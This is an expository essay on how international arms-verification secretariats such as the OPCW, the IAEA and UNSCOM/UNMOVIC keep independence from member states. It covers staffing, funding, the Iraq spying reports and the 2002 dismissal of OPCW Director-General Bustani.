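# Independence Safeguards for International Verification Secretariats

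## What a verification secretariat does and what its independence rests on

A verification secretariat is the permanent technical staff of a treaty organisation. Its inspectors visit sites and take samples, its analysts compare the results with what governments have declared, and its head reports to the member states. Governments set up such bodies because none of them will take a rival's word that forbidden weapons are gone, and few will trust a rival's intelligence service. But the states under inspection also choose the head, fund the secretariat and decide who may enter their territory. Capture occurs when a state, a bloc or a company gains enough hold over the staff to shape what they investigate, find or publish. Independence here means that the staff can reach and report a finding that a powerful member dislikes.

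Most experience with verification secretariats comes from three organisations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has 193 member states and verifies compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors check the destruction of declared stockpiles, visit chemical plants and investigate reports of use.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, verifies that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its 1956 Statute it also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, so many members have reasons other than inspection to value it.

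The CTBTO, also in Vienna, is the preparatory organisation for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions, which has not entered into force. It runs a worldwide network of stations that record ground tremors, sound waves and airborne radioactive particles, and passes the data to its members.

### Who finds the facts and who decides

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* shows the usual design. A Conference of all member states, each with one vote, meets every year. It adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, the staff that carries out inspections. The Conference also elects 41 states to two-year terms on an Executive Council, which supervises the work between sessions. The IAEA has the same three layers: a General Conference, a smaller Board of Governors, and a staff under a Director General. The conference and the council or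 board are the political organs, through which member states direct the staff and decide how to respond to its reports.

The states with the most to inspect help oversee the verification secretariats. On the OPCW Council, 16 of the 41 seats go as a rule to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. The IAEA Statute also reserves Board seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology.

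In principle, the secretariat establishes facts and the political organs decide whether a state has breached its obligations. When doubts about compliance arise, OPCW staff first try to resolve them with the state concerned. If that fails, they must inform the Council. The Council then consults the state, can ask it to remedy the situation by a set date, and can bring the matter to the Conference or, in grave and urgent cases, to the United Nations. At the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "it finds to have occurred" and informs the Security Council.

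The line between finding facts and reaching a verdict is not so clear in practice. The same article of the IAEA Statute makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", which is close to a verdict. OPCW investigators went further in 2020, when they found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces bore responsibility for chemical attacks in March 2017. This was attribution, a finding about who carried out a prohibited act rather than whether it happened. It was the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The case still went to the Council, where states would decide how to respond.

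Voting rules strongly affect whether a secretariat's findings lead to a ruling. The OPCW Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for a substantive decision, so 14 states can block one by abstaining. The IAEA Board needs only a majority of those present and voting on most questions. Equally strong evidence could therefore lead to a ruling by the IAEA Board but not by the OPCW Council.

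### The instruction ban

The oldest protection for staff is the instruction ban, which places one duty on staff and another on states. Under paragraph 46 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article VIII, the Director-General, inspectors and other staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or any other source outside the organisation. Under paragraph 47, each member state must respect the exclusively international character of their work and must not try to influence them in it. Without this duty on states, an inspector could obey the ban and still face pressure from the ministry that controls her next job. Paragraphs 48 and 49 add the privileges and immunities that the organisation and its staff need to work independently.

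Staff must refuse instructions from anyone outside the organization, including chemical companies, but only governments promise not to try to influence the staff. Neither treaty sets a specific penalty for pressuring an inspector. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote.

A bigger limit is that the ban covers only outsiders, not the organization's own political organs. OPCW staff are "responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council", and the IAEA's Director General works under the Board's authority and control. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, said in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that member states fund the Agency and instruct its head, yet the head must be impartial and appear so. The ban therefore protects a secretariat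 from one government acting alone, but much less from a government that can assemble a majority.

The rule goes back to the League of Nations. The first proposal was for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, according to *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture Hammarskjöld (1961) gave at Oxford while he was UN Secretary-General. The founding Covenant did not address the subject, but Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, built an international staff whose regulations barred officials from taking instructions from any government.

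Article 100 of the UN Charter repeated that language almost word for word in 1945. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed it jointly, and the conference accepted it unanimously. The article also placed an explicit duty on governments, because German and Italian Fascist pressure on League officials had shown that a promise from the staff was not enough. Article VII of the IAEA Statute included both duties in 1956, and Article VIII of the chemical weapons treaty later did the same. The oath of the IAEA's Director General still contains a promise to act "with the interest of the Agency only in view", which is close to the League's formula of a century ago.

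### "No neutral men"

In 1960 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev directly attacked the idea behind the ban. Angry at the UN's handling of the Congo crisis, he wanted to replace the single Secretary-General with a troika, with one official each from the Western, Soviet and neutral camps. He told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". If that is true, international officials still act for their own countries, and it is more honest to give each camp its own official.

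Hammarskjöld replied that "neutral" could refer to two different demands. The first, that officials never take a stand on a disputed question, conflicted with the Charter, since member states kept handing the Secretary-General such questions. The second, that no national interest or ideology influence what officials did, was right and achievable. An official may have sympathies and ideals but, like a judge, must recognize them and keep them out of the work. Two weeks later Hammarskjöld told reporters that there was no neutral man but there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

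He was defending himself as well as a principle, because the Soviet government was accusing him personally of bias. I would still say he had the better argument on fact-finding, if not for one gap in it.

Outsiders cannot check the discipline he described, because it takes place inside an official's head. Judges' impartiality rests on secure tenure, protected pay and courts of appeal as well as conscience. A troika would be worse, because if its three heads had to agree, it could issue no finding without the consent of the accused state's own camp.

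The Soviet Union revived the plan after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, then gave it up and accepted U Thant of Burma as acting Secretary-General. The superpowers argued for four more weeks over how many assistants he should have, then let him decide.

### The routes to capture

A government can steer a secretariat in at least seven ways without issuing an order, so it rarely needs to issue one. Treaty drafters have devised a safeguard against each of these methods.

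| Route | What a state can do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Block, bargain over or remove the head | A fixed term, and access to an administrative tribunal, a court for employment disputes between international organisations and their staff |
| Staff | Place loyal nationals, or supply lent staff, experts whom it goes on paying or employing | Hiring on merit by the head, with the organisation as sole employer |
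| Money | Withhold dues, or make voluntary contributions tied to purposes it likes | Assessed contributions, the share of the regular budget that each member must pay |
| Access | Refuse, search or arrest inspectors | Rules on inspector designation (how a state accepts or refuses a named inspector), and immunity from local courts, searches and seizure |
| Mandate | Let the authority to investigate run out | A standing mandate, which lasts until someone ends it, instead of a renewable mandate, which lapses unless states vote to extend it |
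| Evidence | Tamper with samples or sway a laboratory | Chain of custody (an unbroken record of who held each sample), and analysis in several designated laboratories, national ones that have passed the organisation's tests |
| Equipment | Supply or alter monitoring devices so that they give false readings | Authentication, the inspectors' own check that devices and data are genuine |

Some of these safeguards are weaker in the treaty texts than they look in a table. For example, a member of the OPCW or the IAEA loses its vote only once its arrears equal two years' contributions, so a large contributor can leave the organisation short of money for well over a year and still vote on its budget.

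The OPCW's Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve one more. The IAEA's Director General also serves four years, but the IAEA Statute sets no limit on reappointment. A head who hopes for another term has a reason to please the states that vote on reappointment. But a term can also be too short. The drafters of the UN Charter rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because they thought it might impair his independence.

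Hammarskjöld worried most about governments influencing a secretariat through its staffing. In 1945 most member states voted down a proposal to let governments approve the hiring of their own nationals, and some governments then spent years trying to get the same power informally. He accepted that officials on loan could do valuable work, especially on short technical tasks. But an official who will return to a ministry in a year or two has a reason to please the government that will decide on their next promotion. He thought that a secretariat with more than about a third of its staff on loan would struggle to function as an international body.

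### Independence on paper and in practice

In March 2002, the month before the member states dismissed the OPCW's Director-General, the organisation's Legal Adviser argued that nobody could remove him in mid-term. The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) gives the reasoning: the Convention fixes a four-year term, forbids governments to instruct or influence the head, grants the immunities needed for independent work, and contains no clause on dismissal.

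*The evisceration of a disarmament body* (Rigg, 2007) describes quieter pressures at the same organisation. Bob Rigg worked there for nine years and resigned in protest at the dismissal, so his account is partisan. He alleges that the United States delegation cultivated key staff to learn what the Secretariat was planning, and that American employees could not get their contracts extended without its backing. He also points out that the OPCW had almost no financial reserves. If he is right about the contracts, a government could decide which employees stayed even with every formal hiring rule in force.

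Political scientists have tried to measure independence across many organisations, mostly from formal rules. Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, drew up coding rules and applied them to regional integration bodies. Gehring (2023) explains in *International Organizations as Group Actors* that four of their six indicators concern secretariats and similar agents. The other two concern the member states' own bodies: whether they vote or need unanimity, and whether subsidiary bodies can take decisions. Haftel and Thompson concluded that differences in independence largely reflect institutional design, and warned that an autonomous organisation may have very little influence.

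Bauer, Ege and Wagner (2017), in *Konzeptualisierung und Vergleich der Autonomie internationaler Verwaltungen*, scored 20 secretariats, including the IAEA's, using data from 2012 to 2014. They separated autonomy of will, a staff's capacity to form its own aims, from autonomy of action, its capacity to carry them out. They based the scores on eight indicators, including the share of permanent contracts, the number of recent heads promoted from within, the power to set agendas and the source of the budget. On the budget indicator, an organisation scored 1 if it mostly funded itself, 0.5 if it relied on assessed contributions and 0 if it depended on earmarked gifts. Most secretariats were either cohesive or good at forming views that differed from their members', but few were both. The World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the European Commission had the most autonomy of action.

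These scores are a poor measure of how well a secretariat resists capture. One indicator counts a staff as more cohesive, and so more autonomous, when its ten largest nationalities make up more of the total. The OECD, at 84 percent, therefore scores higher than UNESCO, at 35 percent. For an inspectorate, the scoring should be nearly the opposite, because a staff drawn from a few countries gives those countries more employees to pressure. The eight indicators also omit access to sites, custody of samples and control of equipment, and the organizations scored include neither the OPCW nor the CTBTO.

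Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter in the making of global public policies?*, later examined whether secretariats influenced 17 decisions at the UN agencies for food, health, labour and culture, with the help of 69 interviews. They counted a secretariat as influential only if it had a clear preference, worked for it, and got at least part of it into the final text. Secretariats met all three conditions in 11 cases.

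Ege and colleagues studied secretariat staff who were trying to influence policy, and found that formal powers and resources appeared largely irrelevant. A capacity to form independent views helped when an issue was either technically complex or politically contested. When it was both, even secretariats without that capacity could shape the outcome. This is mildly encouraging, because disputes over weapons inspections are usually both. But an inspectorate has to stop other people from influencing its findings, and a secretariat's success in influencing policy is weak evidence that it can do that.

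### The danger of a secretariat that answers to nobody

There is a serious case against maximum independence. Bauer and colleagues note that too much autonomy gives officials outsized influence over policy and raises the question of who holds them responsible. The stakes can be higher in verification than in most policy work, because a mistaken finding could help justify sanctions or a war. Outsiders would also struggle to catch the mistake, because much of the evidence is confidential. The OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015) includes secrecy agreements that run for five years after employment ends.

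The head's power over staff can also threaten a secretariat's independence. Rigg, who wanted the OPCW free of American pressure, complained just as sharply that its next Director-General had abolished the bodies that advised on contract extensions and now had absolute power over every employee. A head with that much power can silence a dissenting inspector as effectively as a hostile government could, and a government that gains control of the head also gains control of the staff.

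Under the treaties, political organs oversee the secretariats. The OPCW Conference can issue guidelines to the Secretariat, and the Council supervises the Secretariat's activities. This is a reasonable check on budgets, methods and general conduct, but a risky one on individual findings, because the state under investigation and its allies may hold seats on the Council. Review by people outside both the chain of command and the national delegations would avoid that conflict, but someone would still have to appoint the reviewers and decide what evidence they may see. These questions came up at the OPCW when its own inspectors disputed its report on an attack in the Syrian town of Douma.

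## The UN inspectors in Iraq: staff lent by governments and staff employed by the UN

Hammarskjöld thought an international secretariat could cope with about a third of its staff on loan. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) borrowed nearly all of its professionals. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were UN employees. The two bodies did much the same job in the same country, so they offer an unusually good comparison of lent and employed staff, though money, technology and politics also changed between them.

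### Borrowed people and borrowed machines

Ewen Buchanan joined UNSCOM in 1995 after a colleague at the British Foreign Office offered him the job and said Britain would pay him. Buchanan told Krasno (2001), in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*, that most of his colleagues had joined the same way. The UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks, while governments paid the professionals. An inspector from the British army stayed on the army's payroll and drew roughly $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs.

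Governments lent the equipment too. France sent protective suits, Britain computers, Germany helicopters and the United States laboratory equipment. The United States also provided a U-2 surveillance aircraft in UN colours, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, and governments supplied satellite images that their own analysts had interpreted.

Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) why it borrowed staff from governments. The Security Council wanted good work at low cost, without a permanent bureaucracy. Many people expected the job to take about a year. UNSCOM also had little money to hire staff. In October 1991 Ekéus reported that it had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts. It relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets until 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 percent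 of the proceeds of Iraqi oil sales. Ekéus spent much of his time asking governments for funds.

Borrowing staff from governments let UNSCOM start quickly, and its first team was in Iraq within two months. It also brought in skills that the UN could hardly have hired, because few people have mass-produced chemical or biological weapons, and most of them come from a handful of states. In the early years, many governments sent their best experts. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that UNSCOM had used some 900 specialists from more than 35 countries by August 1992. National intelligence agencies told inspectors where to look, and the Council on Foreign Relations credits them with evidence that led the IAEA to a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had denied having.

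Relying on staff lent by governments caused practical problems well before anyone wrote about spying. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job. Governments sent less experienced people as the years passed. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspector back for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that their predecessors had known well.

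Lent staff depended on their home governments for their salaries and next jobs, although they were formally as independent as other UN staff. Ekéus said that he contracted them himself and that they had the same obligations as other UN field staff. He later accepted that some of what inspectors learned might get back to their governments, and Buchanan thought this "impossible to police".

### The spying reports

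UNSCOM's work overlapped with American intelligence interests largely because of how Iraq hid its weapons. After Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995, UNSCOM concluded that an organised group was hiding material from it. The group came mostly from the security and intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected the president. From 1996 inspectors targeted these units directly, partly to see how they reacted to surprise visits. Information that could help UNSCOM find weapons could therefore also help a government that wanted to find Saddam Hussein.

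Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led some of these inspections, resigned in 1998 and accused the Clinton administration of undermining the inspectors' work. On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's efforts to collect information on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to the summary of these reports in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

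In March the *Post* described a separate operation, in which American intelligence services had secretly used UNSCOM's premises and equipment to listen to the Iraqi military. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this from the eavesdropping on the security services, which UNSCOM had requested to uncover hidden weapons. UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing of the operation against the military, which was unrelated to its mandate.

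The people involved gave quite different accounts:

- **The US government** confirmed that it had intercepted Iraqi security communications at UNSCOM's request. Officials said that they gave UNSCOM's leaders the part relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The White House would not comment directly on the secret operation, but denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to bring about a change of regime.
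- **Richard Butler**, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus, said "We have never conducted spying for anybody", as quoted by Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. He later added that he had authorised no outside use of UNSCOM's work, and that any such use would have been clearly wrong.
- **Ritter** claimed that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992 and had placed its own people on inspection teams. The *New York Times* noted that his book did not offer proof of everything in it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.
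- **Ekéus** denied in 1999 that he had known of the secret operation. In July 2002 he told Swedish Radio that the United States had sought information well outside UNSCOM's mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts. According to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he also said that there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action, that Russia and others had tried to manipulate UNSCOM too, and that the pressure on him had failed.

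The US government admitted that it gained intelligence about Iraq from cooperating with the inspectors and kept material it had collected while helping them, so these points are reasonably well established. The secret operation is less certain because the reports relied on unnamed officials. Buchanan did not know how much of the reporting was true, although he noticed that nobody in Washington dismissed it as nonsense. It also remains disputed how much UNSCOM's leaders knew and how far the information helped with the air strikes.

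The American denials were narrower than they sounded. A State Department spokesman said that the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko pointed out that this did not rule out collecting information to find weapons and then using it for something else.

Even the admitted conduct is damaging, and a ban on taking instructions from governments would not have prevented it, because nobody needed to give an inspector an improper order. UNSCOM wanted help that only a few governments could give, and the government that gave it could decide what else to do with the results.

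### What the affair cost

UNSCOM lost access to Iraq before the press reports appeared, so the reports did not cause the loss. Iraq stopped weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the last inspectors left just before the American and British air strikes in December. But Iraq had accused inspectors of spying since 1991 and had earlier barred Americans from the teams for a time. According to Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, such accusations gave Iraq "an excuse" to expel the American inspectors and then everybody else.

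The reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return. The Security Council was already split. The United States and Britain wanted full disarmament before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Council members had criticised Butler even before the reports, and in February 1999 he announced that he would not seek another term. Ekéus blamed UNSCOM's failure entirely on politics and the loss of unity in the Council. He is probably right that the split mattered most, but the reports gave governments that already wanted to end UNSCOM a respectable reason to call for it.

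Suspicion of spying continued after UNSCOM ended. In September 2002 Iraq's UN ambassador circulated a letter, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002), that presented Ekéus's radio interview as an admission that the United States had introduced spies as experts. The BBC's account of the interview contains no such admission. By the time of the letter, Iraq had kept inspectors out for almost four years, and UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had resumed work on forbidden missiles during that period.

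### New rules for UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the recommendation did not come mainly from UNSCOM's opponents. That December the Security Council passed resolution 1284, which created a new inspection body, with Russia, France and China abstaining. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, nominated Ekéus to lead it, but the Council agreed on Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had headed the IAEA for 16 years.

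| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly the lending governments | The UN, on fixed-term contracts at headquarters and short-term ones for visiting inspectors |
| Recruitment | Expertise first, with geographical spread where possible | More weight on geography, with a roster from more than 50 countries |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for every inspector |
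| Outside advice | Commissioners who met twice a year and sometimes joined missions | A College of Commissioners, 16 at the start, that met quarterly to review reports and policy |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan | Mostly its own, plus commercial satellite images |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with governments | Inward only |

Blix's rule on intelligence was the sharpest break with past practice. Governments could pass information to UNMOVIC only through Blix or a single office, and UNMOVIC would give no intelligence in return. Its staff could ask for clarification and indicate what kind of information would help. They checked what they received against other sources where they could.

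The Institute for Science and International Security called the rule shortsighted. If inspectors tell a government that its tip was wrong, the government can stop trusting the source, and if the tip was right, it may send better information. Feedback can also help prosecutors catch companies that break export laws. The institute wanted inspectors and governments to exchange information under a controlled procedure, which it distinguished from using inspectors on spying missions. UNMOVIC conceded that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information.

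This is a good argument for limited feedback but a weak one for returning to UNSCOM's methods. An inspector could tell a government whether a suspected machine was at a site without sharing everything learned during the visit. Even that answer could help an air force choose targets, so someone inside the organisation would have to approve and record each answer. For a body trying to get back into Iraq months after a spying scandal, a simple ban on feedback was easier to explain and defend.

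Some of the other changes were smaller than they looked. Ekéus objected to Blix's remark that UNMOVIC would be more of a "UN-style" organisation. He said that UNSCOM had also been a UN body and that Iraqi oil would pay for both. Members of the College sat as individuals, but some still voiced national views. That was partly why UNMOVIC found them useful, since the permanent members of the Security Council could comment informally through them before a dispute reached the Council.

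UNMOVIC also continued to borrow some aircraft and staff, including U-2 and Mirage aircraft and a few medical and communications specialists. A letter released by the U.S. Department of Defense accepted the "UN character" of the inspections while offering more American personnel on secondment. A UN contract could not prove a staff member's loyalty either. As his inspectors reached Baghdad, Blix said he could not rule out spies among them and would order any off the team, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

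### Four months in Iraq

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, under pressure from a newly united Security Council and an American military build-up. Between 27 November and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites. Iraq did not refuse UNMOVIC entry to any site, although it delayed surveillance flights and obstructed private interviews with scientists.

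UNMOVIC found no undeclared chemical or biological weapons and no factories making them, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres and was destroying them when it had to leave. It also found good reason to reject American claims about mobile biological laboratories and about drones built to spread biological weapons. The IAEA concluded that Iraq no longer had significant nuclear capabilities.

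The invasion cut this work short. UNMOVIC had inspected only seven sites in the southern third of the country and had interviewed few of the scientists on its list. Blix still had at least 100 unanswered questions, many of them about anthrax and the nerve agent VX. He recalled in an interview after the invasion that he had warned against treating "not accounted for" as though it meant "existing" (Arms Control Association, *Blix Discusses UNMOVIC Experience As Controversy Over Iraq's Weapons Continues*).

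Later findings supported that caution. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, had fairly free access for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC and did not overturn its conclusions. The American and British governments eventually admitted that they had been wrong. Arms Control Today's retrospective credits UNMOVIC with verifying that Iraq had essentially disarmed, which goes further than Blix did at the time. He had correctly reported that his inspectors had not found weapons and that Iraq had not accounted for all its old ones.

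UN contracts only partly explain UNMOVIC's performance. UNSCOM's borrowed staff had already found or destroyed most of what there was to find, and UNMOVIC inherited their archive. The threat of invasion also made Iraq unusually cooperative about access. Still, UNMOVIC's staff reported findings that contradicted the assumption on which the United States was preparing for war. Few secretariats have faced a harder test of independence, though the findings did not stop the war.

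### The loss of expertise

Critics feared that UNMOVIC was giving up competence for the sake of appearances. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on recruitment and intelligence might hinder inspections. The Washington Institute said some Security Council members were pressing Blix to keep experienced specialists out because they hoped to placate Iraq. Ekéus had heard that some people were advising Blix to hire nobody from UNSCOM and others were advising him to hire everyone.

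Blix kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The loss showed in 2003, when field teams and the analysts writing reports in New York competed for the same few veterans. But UNSCOM had also lost expertise each time a government recalled a good inspector or sent a weaker replacement, whereas UNMOVIC could train people and call them back. Before the inspections began, Blix told PBS's *U.N. Weapons Inspection* that some 220 people had completed training since 2000. Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors had given UNMOVIC time to prepare. A body that had to start within weeks would probably have needed experts lent by governments, at least at first.

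### Staffing rules today

Under paragraph 44 of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, efficiency, competence and integrity are the paramount considerations in hiring, and the Director-General must also give due regard to recruiting as widely as possible. The IAEA Statute has a similar rule, but it also requires the Agency to consider what members contribute to it. This gives large contributors an argument for more posts. Separately, some countries hold top jobs by custom.

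OPCW members have recently pushed harder for geographical balance among staff, and the political organs now follow staff nationality more closely. The Conference adopted an Action Plan on Geographical Representation in November 2023, and the Executive Council approved the Secretariat's deliverables for it the following March. In its decision on the 2026–2027 budget, the Conference urged the Director-General to keep considering geographical and gender balance, and to appoint staff in line with paragraph 44, which still puts competence first (OPCW, 2025).

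UNMOVIC's experience suggests that national balance is worth some effort. Its mixed teams made it hard for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda, and people from countries without weapons programmes sometimes tempered the judgments of specialists from countries that had them. But governments may come to treat posts as theirs to fill. A sensible approach is to set the technical standard first and then use nationality to choose among the candidates who meet it. If too few candidates from a region qualify, it is better to train more than to lower the standard.

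Limits on length of service create a similar tension. OPCW staff must as a rule leave after seven years, which frees posts for other nationalities and prevents lifetime careers. But the organisation also loses the kind of institutional knowledge that UNMOVIC considered essential, and inspectors nearing the end of their service may start looking to their own governments for work. In remarks published by International Information Programs, Blix described a different model at the IAEA. He attributed the Agency's style, which was less confrontational than UNSCOM's, to its long-term staff of some 600 international civil servants in the safeguards department.

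The IAEA still uses lent staff, called "cost-free experts", who work at the Agency while a government covers their cost. Like UNSCOM's inspectors, they bring scarce skills to a body with a tight budget. Keeping them away from findings and giving them technical support work instead may not be enough of a precaution, because a lent expert who looks after cameras or databases may see more than one who helps to write a report. In the *Post*'s account of the secret operation in Iraq, the spies were the technicians who installed and maintained UNSCOM's equipment.

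Employing all staff directly avoids this problem, but it gives the organisation's head more of the power over staff that Rigg complained the head of the OPCW had. UNMOVIC considered the chairman's freedom not to renew a contract one of the advantages of fixed terms.

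## The removal of the chemical weapons watchdog's head in 2002

Direct employment does little to protect inspectors from their own governments if those governments can easily remove the person who employs them. In April 2002 the members of the OPCW dismissed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, three years before his term ended. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then his successor had been in the job for almost a year.

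### From acclamation to dismissal

Bustani took office in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference reappointed him by acclamation for a second term ending on 12 May 2005. He later said that the United States had proposed the early renewal. The letters and rebuttals he circulated in 2002, in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), also quote later American praise. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, called the organisation's achievements "very impressive", and that May the US delegation publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work".

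The Convention allows only two terms, so after the renewal no government could influence Bustani by offering or refusing him a third. A government that wanted him out before 2005 had to persuade him to resign or find a way to remove him.

The United States first tried to remove Bustani by persuasion. In January 2002 its officials asked Brazil to recall him, although he did not work for the Brazilian government. A US official told Brugger (2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*) that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined this quiet effort. Brazil replied that it was satisfied with him and had no say in his future. On 18 February an American diplomat told two members of Bustani's office that he should leave within 30 days if he wanted to protect his reputation. Ten days later the United States asked him directly to resign.

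Bustani refused to resign and offered talks instead. He argued that both American approaches broke the treaty's ban on instructions from governments. In his view, asking Brazil to recall him ignored the international character of his job, and demanding that he resign was such an instruction.

The United States then put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the Executive Council in March. Seventeen members voted for it, short of the 28 it needed, while five voted against and 18 abstained. Even if it had passed, the motion would only have invited Bustani to resign.

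On 22 March the United States requested a special session of the Conference, which needed the support of a third of the members. It was the first such request in the OPCW's history. The session opened on 21 April under a Swiss chairman, Heinrich Reimann. Delegates spent the required 24 hours seeking a consensus and then held a roll call, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Forty-eight states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained, and he lost his post immediately.

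### Why 48 votes were enough

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 145 |
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Majority required | Two-thirds of all members: 28 votes | Two-thirds of those voting for or against: 37 votes |
| Result | Failed | Carried |

Forty-eight votes represented about a third of the membership. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) records that 113 of the 145 members took part. More than a dozen of those 113 could not vote because they were too far behind on their dues.

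The Council and the Conference reached different results mainly because they treat abstentions differently. Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, points out that the Conference needs only two-thirds of those present and voting. Abstentions are therefore not counted there, whereas in the Council they have the effect of a "no" vote. The Council motion would have passed under the Conference's rule, by 17 votes to five, while the Conference motion would have needed 97 votes under the Council's rule, about twice as many as it received.

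On 2 April Bustani wrote to the foreign ministers of states outside the Council that an abstention would help the motion, and that opponents of his dismissal had to vote against it. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against the motion, he would have kept his job. France, Argentina, Chile, Indonesia and South Africa were among the abstainers. Most European states, Japan and India voted for dismissal. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against it.

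Financial pressure may have swayed some of these votes, though it remains unclear how many. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and Bustani said it had threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. Some observers suspected that governments supported the motion to save the organisation's finances, a risk for any body that relies on a few large contributors. After the vote, a US official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of what it still owed.

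### Mismanagement or Iraq

The American case against Bustani was mostly about management. Mahley (2002), the US ambassador to the OPCW, told delegates in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* that problems in running the Secretariat had come up at almost every one of the Council's 28 meetings. He accused Bustani of disdaining the Council, making arbitrary decisions about staff and failing to give members reliable financial information. Mahley also blamed him for overspending in 2000 and managing finances poorly afterwards, but conceded that Bustani had not caused all of the OPCW's money troubles.

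The State Department said that the OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections in 2002. A US paper also accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections at industrial sites in five states that had complained to him. A US official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee, was the last straw.

Bustani answered the charges. He wrote that no auditor had reported mismanagement and that the chief financial officers since 1993 had all been Americans nominated by Washington. He blamed the cuts in inspections on inadequate budgets and late payments by members. In 2001 the OPCW could spend only €56 million of the €59.6 million due to it, because the rest did not arrive in time. The United States itself owed €1.6 million. He said he could not have chosen targets for punitive inspections by himself, because every inspection plan needed four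 signatures. He offered to let an independent body investigate him, and said the United States turned this down.

Mahley's most damaging evidence was a document in which, he said, Bustani privately offered to replace Gee with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if this would make the special session unnecessary. Mahley said the United States received it on 5 April, the same day Bustani sent all the members' foreign ministers a paper refusing to give large contributors special treatment. Washington rejected the offer. If Mahley quoted the document fairly, Bustani was ready to trade a senior post for his own job while publicly defending the Secretariat's independence.

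Bustani and his supporters thought the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened it to OPCW inspectors at a time when it was keeping UN inspectors out. He pointed out that the Security Council had called on Iraq to join and that the Conference had told him to seek universal membership. The United States called his role in Iraq inappropriate in its paper on his failings, so Iraq was part of the American complaint from the start.

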